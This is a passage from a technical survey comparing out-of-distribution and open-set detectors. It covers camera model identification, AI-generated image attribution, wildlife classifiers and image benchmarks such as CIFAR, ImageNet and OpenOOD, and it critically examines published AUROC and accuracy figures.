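| PostMax | 0.942 | 18.3% | 0.806 | 58.5% |
| Agreement | 0.934 | 14.9% | 0.954 | 16.7% |

The agreement score ranked third by AUROC on the African data and second on the Swedish data, although the paper's text also gives the Swedish AUROC as 0.951. Huo and colleagues present consistency as its main advantage, since PostMax and NNGuide each did best on one dataset and much worse on the other. But ViM was just as consistent. Its AUROC differed by 0.008 between the datasets, compared with 0.019 for the agreement score, and its FPR95 was slightly lower than the agreement score's on both.

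The gain over softmax confidence on the African data was only 0.003 in AUROC, though the FPR95 fell by more than four percentage points. The test design may partly explain the larger gain on the Swedish data. The unknown animals came from the same source as the African training images, so they could differ from the Swedish training images in landscape and camera as well as species. BioCLIP-2, which supplied the features, was also probably trained on pictures of many of the "unknown" species, so these were new only to the small classifier. Huo and colleagues report only the product of the three factors, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the agreement itself and how much from requiring both distributions to be confident.

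## A test on photographs from unknown cameras

An investigator who wants to know which camera model took a photograph may have sample images from only some of the possible models. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers that either name one of 18 known camera models or reject the photograph as unknown. The test included a one-class SVM, open-set nearest neighbours (OSNN), nearest class mean (NCM) with cosine distance and thresholded softmax, but no isolation forest. Mendes Júnior also led the 2017 paper that introduced OSNN.

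### The experiment

Cameras leave faint statistical traces in their images, for example when they fill in missing colour values. The 13,000 photographs from known models all came from the Dresden Image Database. The unknown models came from ISA Unicamp, with about 9,000 photographs from 35 models, and Flickr Unicamp, with about 11,000 from more than 250 models. The researchers left out ISA Unicamp models that also appear in the Dresden collection.

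They cut 32 patches of 64 by 64 pixels from each photograph, classified each patch separately and took a majority vote. The vote can turn a small difference in the cut-off into a large difference in how many photographs are rejected. A detector that rejected each patch independently with a probability of 0.4 would reject most of the patches in 9% of photographs, and raising the probability to 0.6 would increase that to 84%. Patches from the same photograph resemble one another, so the real effect is probably smaller.

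The classifiers used five sets of features. Two were hand-crafted statistics of neighbouring pixels, with 338 and 1,372 entries. The other three came from layers of a network trained to recognise the 18 known camera models. Two of these layers have 128 entries each, and the last has 18 logits, one for each known model. With 12 classifiers and three ways of tuning them, there were 180 combinations.

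### Where each boundary fell

The table shows the best of the 15 combinations for each detector, judged by the average of its accuracy on known and unknown cameras. For a known camera, only the right model name counts as correct. The next subsection explains the tuning protocols.

| Detector | Features | Tuning | Known cameras | Unknown cameras | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-SVM | 128 entries | Open | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.827 |
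| Softmax confidence | 18 logits | NetOpen | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.785 |
| OSNN | 18 logits | NetOpen | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.784 |
| NCM | 18 logits | Open | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.734 |
| One-class SVM | 18 logits | Open | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.674 |

The best method, an SVM with probability of inclusion (PI-SVM), trains one SVM per camera model to separate that model from the other known ones. It then uses the camera model's most extreme training examples to convert the SVM's scores into probabilities, according to *Reliable Camera Model Identification Using Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2021). Unlike softmax probabilities, these probabilities do not have to add up to 1, so they can all be low for an unknown camera.

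The one-class SVM, fitted separately to each camera model, set boundaries so tight that it rejected most photographs from known cameras. NCM was too permissive and accepted 39% of the photographs from unknown cameras. Its use of cosine distance may have contributed, since cosine distance ignores magnitude and so treats weak logits from an unknown camera as close to a known camera's if their pattern is similar. Softmax and OSNN had stricter boundaries than NCM, and PI-SVM balanced the two kinds of error most evenly of the five methods.

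Mendes Júnior and colleagues also report a detection accuracy, which ignores whether a detector identifies the correct known camera model. Their figures match ordinary accuracy on a test set in which 21% of photographs come from known cameras. This makes it possible to calculate how many photographs from known cameras each detector rejected.

| Detector | Known photographs rejected | Unknown photographs rejected | Detection accuracy |
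|---|---|---|---|
| PI-SVM | 11% | 79% | 81.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 28% | 85% | 82.2% |
| OSNN | 32% | 89% | 84.4% |
| NCM | 11% | 61% | 67.2% |
| One-class SVM | 59% | 96% | 84.7% |
| Rejecting everything | 100% | 100% | 79.3% |

The one-class SVM has the highest detection accuracy in the table, although it rejects more than half of the photographs from known cameras. Most of the test photographs come from unknown cameras, so even a detector that rejected every photograph would score less than two percentage points below PI-SVM.

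### Tuning with simulated unknown classes

A developer must choose the classifiers' settings, such as a kernel width or a threshold, before seeing any real unknowns. The study's three protocols differ in which classes serve as unknowns while the developer chooses these settings.

| Protocol | Models used to fit the classifier during the search | Models that play the unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All 18 known models | None |
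| Open | Nine of the known models | The other nine |
| NetOpen | All 18 known models | The remaining Dresden models |

Once the search has chosen the settings, all three protocols fit the final classifier to the 18 known models.

In the Closed protocol, every photograph comes from a known camera, so rejecting one always counts as an error and a stricter threshold can never improve the accuracy. For OSNN, a threshold of 1, which accepts every input, is always among the best choices.

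The Open protocol does reward rejection, using the same idea as OSNN's original threshold search. But the feature network has already learned to recognise all 18 models, including the nine treated as unknown, so its features may separate these models better than they would separate new ones. The search also uses only nine classes, while the final classifier uses 18. Adding classes can only bring the nearest other class closer, which raises OSNN's ratios, so a threshold tuned on nine classes may reject too many photographs from known models when there are 18.

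NetOpen avoids both problems by using extra camera models that the network has never seen, but these brought little benefit. The best average accuracy was 0.827 with Open, 0.799 with Closed and 0.785 with NetOpen. In 360 comparisons across classifiers, features and measures, Open did better than NetOpen in 188 and worse in 172. NetOpen's average margin when it did better was larger than Open's, at 10.5% against 7.8%, so the two were about equal overall.

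Mendes Júnior and colleagues conclude that developers can tune an open-set classifier with known classes alone, which is useful because extra classes may be hard to obtain. But their test drew the extra camera models only from the Dresden collection, which also supplied the known models. The unknown models came from elsewhere, so extra models from another collection might have helped more.

### A poor ranking or a poor cut-off

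Each detector in the study has a single operating point, so a low average accuracy could mean that it ranks photographs badly or that its cut-off is in the wrong place. Only NCM's result clearly points to a worse ranking than PI-SVM's, because both rejected 11% of known photographs but PI-SVM rejected many more of the unknown ones. The features don't explain the difference, because NCM also did worse when both used the same 128 features and the Open protocol. It rejected about 16% of known photographs and 53% of unknown ones, which was more of the known and fewer of the unknown than PI-SVM rejected.

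Among the other four detectors, PI-SVM rejects the smallest share of photographs from both known and unknown cameras, followed by softmax, OSNN and the one-class SVM. A single ranking of the photographs with four different cut-offs could produce all of these results, so the one-class SVM may have ranked the photographs well but used too strict a cut-off. The comparison would have been more informative if every cut-off had been set to reject the same share of held-back photographs from known cameras.

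Results at a single cut-off can be misleading. With the 128 features and the Open protocol, softmax rejected every photograph. This gives an average accuracy of 0.5, which does not measure how well its scores rank the photographs. Mendes Júnior and colleagues use this setting to compare earlier methods, and PI-SVM leads softmax by 32.7 percentage points. The lead is 4.2 points when each method has its own best setting.

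The accuracies for these best settings are also optimistic, because the researchers selected the settings by their results on the test photographs. Softmax and OSNN differ by only 0.0006, which is too little to rank them when each result is the best of 15 combinations. Both needed the extra Dresden models to reach their best result, while PI-SVM did not. The same problem affects the study's attempt to combine classifiers by majority vote, where the best of more than a million combinations reached an average accuracy of 0.852, about 2.5 points above PI-SVM alone.

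The results for all 12 classifiers also give little support to the idea that a detector needs a special design for unknown classes. Extra-trees, an ordinary classifier made of randomised decision trees, came second with an average accuracy of 0.819 when the researchers thresholded its class probabilities. They object that it can accept inputs far from all the training data, whereas PI-SVM's accepted region is bounded, but this did not hurt its accuracy much in this test. The Weibull-calibrated SVM, which was designed for open-set problems, came last with 0.508 and recognised only 3% of photographs from known cameras.

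The choice of features mattered more than the choice among the five detectors in the table. The best average accuracy was 0.827 with features from the network, but 0.683 and 0.577 with the two hand-crafted sets. With the weaker hand-crafted set, the best classifier rejected 99% of unknown photographs but recognised only 17% of known ones. Mendes Júnior and colleagues suggest that pixel statistics are unreliable on such small patches. This fits a later result by Lorch and colleagues, who computed the same 338 statistics on full-resolution images and identified ten known camera models with 98% accuracy.

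### Training a detector on known unknowns

A detector can also be trained on simulated unknown classes. In *Towards Open Set Camera Model Identification Using a Deep Learning Framework*, Bayar and Stamm (2018) proposed two ways to detect unknown camera models from a neural network's features. One sets a threshold on a confidence score, and the other trains a new classifier to separate the known camera models from a set of "known unknown" ones. They reported 97.74% accuracy in detecting unknown camera models.

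Mendes Júnior and colleagues tried the second approach with an SVM and with extra-trees, using the remaining Dresden camera models as the known unknowns. Of the photographs from unknown cameras in the other two collections, the SVM rejected none and extra-trees rejected only 0.24%. Both had a detection accuracy of about 21%, the share of photographs in the test that came from known cameras. PI-SVM, which used the same logits and was tuned with the same extra camera models, rejected 71% of the photographs from unknown cameras and 12% of those from known ones.

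PI-SVM draws its boundaries from the known models and uses the extra models only to help choose a few settings. The binary classifier instead learns its whole boundary by contrasting the two groups of Dresden models, and photographs from other sources can fall on either side of it. An explicit "other" class has the same weakness, as the keyboard and porcupine example showed. Mendes Júnior and colleagues expect that a different set of known unknowns could change the result drastically. They did not vary the cut-off, so they may have missed useful information in the classifiers' scores.

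The result shows that a detector trained on known unknowns can fail completely when the real unknowns come from somewhere else. It doesn't show that Bayar and Stamm's figure was wrong. The two studies used different networks, and Mendes Júnior and colleagues describe theirs as the first large-scale test of the problem on independent datasets.

### Later camera studies

Lorch and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using AUROC instead of accuracy at one cut-off. They treated ten camera models from the Dresden collection as known and 16 others as unknown. They trained on one device of each known model and tested on different devices of that model. All three methods used the 338 pixel statistics from full-resolution images. PI-SVM had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for a method that combines one-class SVMs with an ordinary SVM.

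This suggests that the one-class SVM ranks inputs worse as well as having a strict cut-off, but the evidence is incomplete. Lorch and colleagues don't specify which score they used for the one-class SVM, which in its usual form only accepts or rejects inputs. If they computed the AUROC from those decisions, it would equal the average of the accept and reject accuracies at one cut-off, and it couldn't separate the effect of a poor ranking from that of a strict cut-off.

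The best of the three was a Gaussian process, a kernel classifier that gives a range of plausible predictions for each input. Lorch and colleagues used the variance of these predictions as the unfamiliarity score and obtained an AUROC of 0.94. The Gaussian process's advantage over PI-SVM disappeared on images cropped to 128 by 128 pixels.

The source of the unknown photographs may also matter. Pan, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Camera Model Identification Through Uncertainty Estimation*, trained networks on five camera models from the Dresden collection and tested them on photographs from unknown cameras in the same collection and from smartphones in another.

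| Score | Unknown Dresden cameras, AUROC | Smartphones from another collection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Entropy of a deep ensemble | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The smartphones were much easier to detect with both scores. This may be because phones process images differently from the older cameras in the Dresden collection, or because the collections differ in other ways, such as compression. In the study by Mendes Júnior and colleagues, every unknown photograph came from a different collection than the known ones, so some of their detectors' accuracy could have come from differences between the collections rather than between the cameras.

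### Unknown image generators

Researchers now study a similar problem with AI-generated images, where the task is to name the generator or reject it as unknown. The open-set tests in two 2026 studies use only scores from the classifier's output, so they do not repeat the camera study's comparison with older detectors. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) instead fits a density model to the features of known generators and rejects images with a low likelihood.

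In *Face-trace*, Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026) tested three output scores on synthetic faces from ten known and ten unknown generators. They set each score's cut-off to reject 5% of held-out images from known generators. Generalized entropy is a variant of entropy that is more sensitive to small departures from a fully confident prediction.

| Score | AUROC | Known images rejected | Unknown images rejected | Average accuracy |
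|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.885 | 5.3% | 44.1% | 69.4% |
| Generalized entropy | 0.888 | 5.2% | 45.4% | 70.1% |
| Energy | 0.886 | 5.5% | 48.0% | 71.3% |

The three scores rank the images almost equally well, and each cut-off comes close to its false-alarm target, but at these cut-offs the scores miss more than half of the unknown images. The average accuracy is low partly because the target is strict. If the scores of known and unknown images were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.885 would allow an average accuracy of about 80% at the best cut-off, with about 20% false alarms.

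Results also depend on which generators are unknown, so a single split can mislead. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) averages its results over four splits. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) uses five random splits of 27 generators, each with 17 known and 10 unknown. Like the camera study, it classifies patches of 64 by 64 pixels and combines the results for each image. Its unfamiliarity score is the classifier's margin for its top class and requires no extra outlier data.

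They measured performance with the open-set classification rate curve, which plots the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. The area under this curve averaged 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.037 over the five splits. This area cannot exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy on known generators, which averaged 0.958. The system was worst at rejecting images from fine-tuned versions of known generators. These versions retain the original's traces, and the classifier confidently assigned their images to a related known generator.

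## Comparisons on image classification, from digits to ImageNet

Most comparisons of OOD detectors use images of digits, clothing, animals and everyday objects. Early comparisons used small images and simple networks, and some older detectors did well. Later ones used larger photographs and better networks, which changed the ranking of the detectors.

### Tuning on one unfamiliar dataset and testing on another

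Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, argued that many published results were too optimistic because researchers tuned and tested a detector on the same two datasets. Each of their own experiments used a familiar dataset, an unfamiliar one for choosing the cut-off and other settings, and a different unfamiliar one for the test. They ran about 10,000 experiments, 308 for each method. The familiar datasets ranged from MNIST digits to STL-10, a collection of 96-by-96-pixel photographs. The unfamiliar data included other image collections and two kinds of random noise.

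The tests used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A network trained to separate the familiar dataset from the tuning dataset was almost perfect on those two, but its average accuracy on the third dataset was only 68%. If it accepted every familiar image, that accuracy means it caught only 36% of the unfamiliar ones. The detectors trained on "known unknown" cameras failed in the same way.

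The simplest method in the study measured the distance from an image's raw pixels to those of the nearest training image. On average, it beat both softmax confidence and a deep ensemble of five networks. It matched or beat the other methods on small images, but its accuracy fell to nearly 50% on larger ones. ODIN did best on the larger images, where the methods' average accuracies ranged from only 60% to 78%.

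Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the number of classes affected performance more than the number of pixels did. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, all of the same size, but most methods did much worse on CIFAR-100. Pixel distance also did better on STL-10, which has ten classes, than on Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller images but 200 classes.

The accuracies look low beside the AUROCs in other papers partly because they include errors from choosing a cut-off on one unfamiliar dataset and applying it to another. The ODIN cut-off from the opening section, which missed about half of the house numbers, would have an accuracy of only 72% on equal numbers of familiar images and house numbers, despite ODIN's AUROC of 0.899.

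The study's results for uncertainty scores were also discouraging. Monte Carlo dropout with seven passes beat the ensemble, which takes more computation to train, but an SVM fitted to the logits of a single network beat both. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that the ensemble did worse because it was trained on deliberately altered images, so the result may not apply to ordinary ensembles. They did not test a one-class SVM or an isolation forest.

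### Classical detectors on the same layers

Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested both of these detectors alongside neighbour distance, using the same layers of small networks for all three. They computed a score at each of $M$ layers and averaged the results. For neighbour distance, the score is

$$T(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{r_k(g_i(x))}{Q_i}$$

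where $g_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$, $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example at that layer, and $Q_i$ is the average of this distance for familiar inputs. Dividing by $Q_i$ prevents layers with large numbers from dominating the average. The experiments used $k = 1$.

They also trained the networks with label smoothing. A classifier normally trains towards a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With label smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the targets become 0.91 and 0.01. This tends to pull the features of each class closer together, and the hypothesis in the paper's title is that this happens faster for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

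For a network trained on MNIST and tested on the digits of EMNIST, another handwriting collection, the AUROC was 0.835 for softmax confidence, 0.966 for neighbour distance, 0.794 for the one-class SVM and 0.346 for the isolation forest. Label smoothing slightly reduced the AUROC for neighbour distance, to 0.950. EMNIST digits belong to the same ten classes as MNIST digits, so this test measures how well a detector distinguishes one collection of digits from another. A digit classifier should arguably accept most of these images.

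The next table shows each network's average AUROC over the unfamiliar datasets, excluding tests on mirrored copies of the familiar images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CelebA contains faces, which the network classified only as smiling or not smiling.

| Familiar data | Softmax confidence | Neighbour distance | Neighbour distance, smoothed labels | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
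|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.852 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.706 | 0.453 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.640 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.827 | 0.259 |
| SVHN | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.893 | 0.659 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.585 | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.573 | 0.441 |
| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.447 | 0.384 |

Neighbour distance outperformed softmax confidence by a wide margin on digits and clothing. On SVHN and CelebA, it was barely ahead with ordinary training, and most of its advantage came from label smoothing, which changes the features but not the detector.

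The isolation forest did worse than chance in 20 of the 31 tests. Unfamiliar images may have been near the middle of the feature space, where forests give low unfamiliarity scores. Or the scores may have had the wrong sign. On the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROCs of the forest and the one-class SVM add up to between 0.999 and 1.044 in every test, as they would if one detector ranked the images in roughly the reverse order of the other. Reversing the forest's scores would raise its AUROC on EMNIST from 0.346 to 0.654, still well below the AUROCs of softmax confidence and neighbour distance.

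Bahri and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, neighbour distance can catch every unfamiliar input while wrongly flagging few familiar ones. The proof requires the number of neighbours, $k$, to be at least $2^8 \log(2/\delta)^2 \, d \log n$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ features, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For the MNIST network, with 256 features per hidden layer and $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum is several million. MNIST has only 60,000 training images and the experiments used one neighbour, so the theorem does not explain the results.

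### ImageNet and Places

Roady and colleagues compared detectors on much larger datasets. They trained one 18-layer network on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 scene classes from Places. They tested each network on the remaining classes of its own dataset, images from the other dataset, and Gaussian noise. The table gives the AUROC for the two sets of photographs.

| Score | ImageNet network, Places images | ImageNet network, held-out classes | Places network, ImageNet images | Places network, held-out classes |
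|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| ODIN | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| OpenMax | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.797 | 0.625 |
| One-class SVM | 0.828 | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.617 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

The best detector on one network could be the worst on the other. ODIN led both ImageNet tests but did no better than chance on Places. Roady and colleagues attribute this to the networks' accuracy, which was 78% on the ImageNet classes and only 55% on the Places classes. When a classifier is often unsure about familiar images, a score based on its outputs cannot easily separate them from unfamiliar ones. Mahalanobis distance was the best score for detecting held-out Places classes but the worst for detecting Places images on the ImageNet network, where it detected even held-out ImageNet classes more easily.

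On the ImageNet network, the one-class SVM matched softmax confidence on images from Places but did much worse on held-out classes. This could be because it was tuned on Gaussian noise, which can leave the kernel too wide to reject new classes. The results on noise, including ODIN's AUROC of 1.000 on ImageNet, are weak evidence because the tuning used the same kind of input.

In another experiment, they trained the networks to give uncertain outputs and weak features for "background" images from the other dataset. For the one-class SVM on the Places network, this raised the AUROC on ImageNet images from 0.624 to 0.901, but on held-out Places classes only from 0.617 to 0.655. Much of the larger gain may come from using ImageNet images both as background in training and as outliers in testing.

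The peer-reviewed version, *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), avoids this overlap. It uses indoor scenes from Places as the background and outdoor scenes for the test, with ImageNet as the only familiar dataset. It uses the same kind of measure as Livne and colleagues' tests on image generators, so the network's accuracy limits the score to about 0.78. On held-out ImageNet classes, ODIN scored 0.714, softmax confidence 0.688 and Mahalanobis distance 0.502.

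They then tested ODIN's two parts separately and found that a well-chosen temperature alone provided much of ODIN's benefit with almost no overhead. The full method reduced the number of images processed per second by nearly a third and used more than three times as much memory. The best temperature for detection also differed from the one that made the network's confidence match its accuracy, so developers can't rely on ordinary calibration to find it.

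### Which detectors current benchmarks include

OpenOOD, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, brought methods from several fields into one codebase. Its 2022 edition has 35 methods and nine benchmarks, including one for defects in industrial products and four for open-set recognition. It includes neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, but not the one-class SVM, the isolation forest, the local outlier factor or open-set nearest neighbours. Its four anomaly detectors are newer image methods, including Deep SVDD, the neural counterpart of the one-class SVM, and PatchCore, which stores a sample of the familiar features and searches it for neighbours.

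This selection leaves a gap in the evidence on one-class SVMs and isolation forests. Their results come from scattered studies that often used default settings, while researchers have repeatedly improved neighbour and Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet. The absence of one-class SVMs and isolation forests from a benchmark is not evidence that they would do badly on it, though neighbour distance did better in most of the few direct comparisons.

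Yang and colleagues found that some of the best results came from simple changes to how the training images are prepared, which improve the network without changing how the score is computed. Scores applied to an already trained network generally did no worse than methods that need special training. Training on extra unfamiliar data seemed unnecessary, although they add that this may need further study. The large gain that Liu and colleagues got from outlier training, described earlier, suggests that the benefit depends on which outliers a developer can get.

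OpenOOD's division into near and far OOD doesn't reliably predict which images are hard to detect. For ImageNet, it counts iNaturalist's plants and animals as near and textures as far. But in Müller and Hein's 2025 tests, Mahalanobis distance on scaled features detected nearly all the iNaturalist images and accepted about a third of the textures as in-distribution. It did worst on the new object classes in SSB-hard, where it accepted more than half of the images.

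### The same detectors on better features

In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) ran the same detectors on two networks to see how much the network matters. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other was a Swin Transformer, which classified every familiar dataset slightly more accurately. They measured neighbour distance as the average cosine distance to the ten nearest training images. The table shows the AUROC for a near-OOD test, in which one of the two CIFAR datasets is familiar and the other is unfamiliar.

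| Score | CIFAR-10 familiar, ResNet | CIFAR-10 familiar, Swin | CIFAR-100 familiar, ResNet | CIFAR-100 familiar, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.927 | 0.969 | 0.786 | 0.947 |
| Entropy | 0.932 | 0.969 | 0.800 | 0.956 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.870 | 0.990 | 0.699 | 0.913 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.932 | 0.985 | 0.834 | 0.949 |
| Isolation forest | 0.639 | 0.925 | 0.612 | 0.591 |
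| Neighbour distance | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.804 | 0.957 |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, switching from ResNet to Swin raised the AUROC of every score except the isolation forest by at least 0.11. Replacing softmax confidence with the best detector raised AUROC by only 0.05 on ResNet and 0.01 on Swin.

The choice of detector mattered more when the datasets were very different. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar data, the ResNet's softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.945 for neighbour distance and 0.997 for Mahalanobis distance. The network's features contained nearly all the information to separate the two datasets, but its output did not. Swapping the datasets raised the AUROC of softmax confidence to 0.983, so results in one direction are a poor guide to results in the other.

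The isolation forest was the weakest of the six on both CIFAR datasets and both networks but, unlike the forest in Bahri and colleagues' study, it had an AUROC of at least 0.59 in all 12 tests. On CIFAR-100 it did not improve with the better network. The forest fitted to softmax outputs also did badly on that dataset, so the large number of classes is again a likely cause.

Kuan and Mueller recommend neighbour distance and describe it as stable across different numbers of neighbours. It was stable with Swin, but on the ResNet with CIFAR-100 the AUROC fell from 0.809 with five neighbours to 0.769 with 100. Adding the class probabilities to the feature vectors made almost no difference. Both worked at Cleanlab, a company that distributes the best-scoring methods from the study, but the evidence on the networks doesn't depend on which detector they favour.

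It is less clear which property of a network improves detection. Roady and colleagues varied the depth and width of one type of network and found that detection improved as classification accuracy did. Shafaei and colleagues reported the opposite for two different types. ResNet-50 was the more accurate classifier on average (95.1% against 91.8%), but most output-based scores did better on VGG-16, an older design. The accuracy gap comes entirely from Tiny ImageNet, without which the averages are 96.2% for ResNet and 96.3% for VGG. They also measured accuracy on the data used to develop the networks, so it may be a poor guide to performance on new images. The two studies are therefore compatible. Accuracy is a useful guide to detection within one family of networks, but it doesn't determine how well a detector works.

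### Feature collapse

A network may give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. This can limit every detector.

In the worked example, the first coordinate is enough to separate the classes, so a network could keep it and discard the second. The point (2, 5) would then have the same feature as the centre of class B, (2, 0). Its distance to the nearest training point is 4 in the original coordinates but zero in feature space, and no choice of kernel, threshold or number of neighbours can recover the difference. Distance can still detect Q and R because they differ from the training points in the coordinate the network kept.

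According to Roady and colleagues, the basic reason near OOD detection is hard is that a classifier learns to ignore variation that may distinguish a new class. Training on a few broad classes should make this worse, since the network needs fewer distinctions.

In Bahri and colleagues' study, a face network trained only to tell whether a person was smiling loses information on the way to the output. The table gives the AUROC of neighbour distance at single layers of this network after ordinary training. The unfamiliar images are ImageNet photographs and handwritten characters from Omniglot.

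| Layer | ImageNet photographs | Omniglot characters |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.475 | 0.586 |
| One layer before | 0.709 | 0.959 |
| Two layers before | 0.622 | 0.964 |
| Three layers before | 0.583 | 0.993 |

Every row uses the same detector and network. At the logits, the detector distinguished ImageNet photographs from faces no better than chance, but one layer earlier its AUROC was 0.709. Using still earlier layers improved detection of handwritten characters, which differ from faces in basic visual properties, but worsened detection of photographs, so no single layer was best for both.

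Distance can detect unfamiliar inputs poorly even when the features have not collapsed. For house numbers on the CIFAR-10 network, neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.384, so the house numbers tended to lie closer to the training images than new CIFAR-10 images did. But softmax confidence reached 0.725 on the same network, which would be impossible if the house numbers and CIFAR-10 images had identical features. One possible reason is that Bahri and colleagues did not scale the feature vectors to length 1, so unfamiliar images with short vectors could seem close to the training images. Roady and colleagues show such short vectors in two-dimensional plots for a digit network. The network placed most pictures of clothing around the origin and few in the outer regions where softmax is overconfident.

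Raw pixels avoid collapse because they discard nothing, but pixel distance also counts differences in position, lighting and background. This may explain why it worked for small digits and failed on larger photographs. Learned representations aren't always better. Shafaei and colleagues also searched for neighbours among the codes of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and this worked worse than using pixels.

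Pretraining on a large and varied collection can help a network keep more distinctions, because it has to separate many classes before it learns the familiar ones. This fits Pearce and colleagues' near-perfect results with a network pretrained on ImageNet. But if the pretraining data included the supposedly unfamiliar classes, as they probably did in the wildlife test with BioCLIP-2, the result doesn't show how the network would represent a class it had never seen.

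### Familiar classes in unfamiliar test sets

Some test sets contain images that show familiar classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them loses points. Suppose that a share $q$ of the "unfamiliar" images is really familiar and that a perfect detector scores those images like any other familiar image. It wins every comparison against the other unfamiliar images and, on average, half of those against the mislabelled ones, so its AUROC is

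$$(1 - q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

At the cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones, so its FPR95 is $0.95q$. The table applies these formulas to the overlap that Yang and colleagues found while preparing OpenOOD.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar test set | Overlapping images | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
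| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 1,207 of 10,000 | 0.940 | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 2,502 of 10,000 | 0.875 | 23.8% |
| Either | Places365 | 1,305 of about 36,500 | 0.982 | 3.4% |

Many papers report improvements smaller than these losses. The overlap can also change the ranking of detectors, because a detector that responds to image style could flag the mislabelled images along with the rest and so score higher than one that correctly recognised their content.

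Researchers differ on what counts as overlap. Shafaei and colleagues identified nine classes that CIFAR-100 shares with Tiny ImageNet. OpenOOD's 2,502 overlapping images make up a quarter of the Tiny ImageNet test set, equivalent to about 50 of its 200 classes. In the first version of their study, Roady and colleagues removed 18 classes that ImageNet and Places share. For the peer-reviewed version, they searched a dictionary of word relations for broader and narrower terms and removed 103 Places categories.

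Labels can't reveal every overlap, because a photograph may show several things. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues tested classifiers of plants and animals on ImageNet images, excluding those tagged as organisms. Their detector wrongly accepted one image that was labelled "furniture" but looked like a familiar one. It detected 97.0% of unfamiliar images when they used only images of cars, which leave little room for overlap, compared with 85.8% for the whole set. They consider such a clean test too easy to be informative. Checking the images by hand is slower, but it removes the errors and keeps the difficult cases.

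### Combined scores

Detectors fail on different inputs, so combining them can work better than using any one alone. Hogeweg and colleagues computed 19 scores for each image, including softmax confidence, several neighbour distances and the length of the feature vector. They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to combine the scores into one. Unlike an isolation forest, it learns from examples labelled as familiar or unfamiliar.

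One of their tests used a classifier of 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway. They set each cut-off to reject 1% of the familiar images that the classifier got right.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Other Norwegian organisms | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet images without organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |

The combined score also clearly beat the best single score, softmax confidence with a temperature of 2, but its advantage may be smaller in practice. The test images make up about a fifth of each unfamiliar collection, and the random forest appears to have been trained on the rest. That would make it a supervised detector trained on the same kinds of unfamiliar image as those in the test, whereas softmax confidence had no such training. The 68% accuracy of Shafaei and colleagues' binary detector shows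 how badly this kind of training can transfer. A forest with only 19 inputs is less able to memorise details than a network that takes every pixel as input, but only a test on a different unfamiliar collection could show how well it transfers.

The results also depended on how Hogeweg and colleagues treated misclassified familiar images. With a classifier of eight broad groups of organisms, one version of the combined score detected 78.0% of unfamiliar images when these mistakes counted as familiar and 86.5% when they were left out. The AUROC rose only from 0.982 to 0.988. Hogeweg and colleagues argue that flagging such mistakes is useful. Their main version flagged 22.5% of the confident, serious ones, while softmax confidence flagged none.

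The most useful scores varied between classifiers. Neighbour distances contributed most for the classifier of eight broad groups, and temperature-scaled softmax contributed most for those of Norwegian vertebrates and iNaturalist species. Scores that were weak alone still helped in combination. But a random forest needs examples of unfamiliar images to learn how to combine the scores, and it may combine them badly if those examples are unrepresentative.

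ViM, one of the methods in the wildlife test, needs no such examples. It uses the logits and the length of what Yang and colleagues call the feature residual, the part of the feature vector outside the familiar data's main directions. In the worked example, the main direction is horizontal, so this length is the distance from the horizontal axis.

| Point | Energy | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| P | −4.00 | 0.5 |
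| Q | −20.00 | 0 |
| R | −0.69 | 0 |
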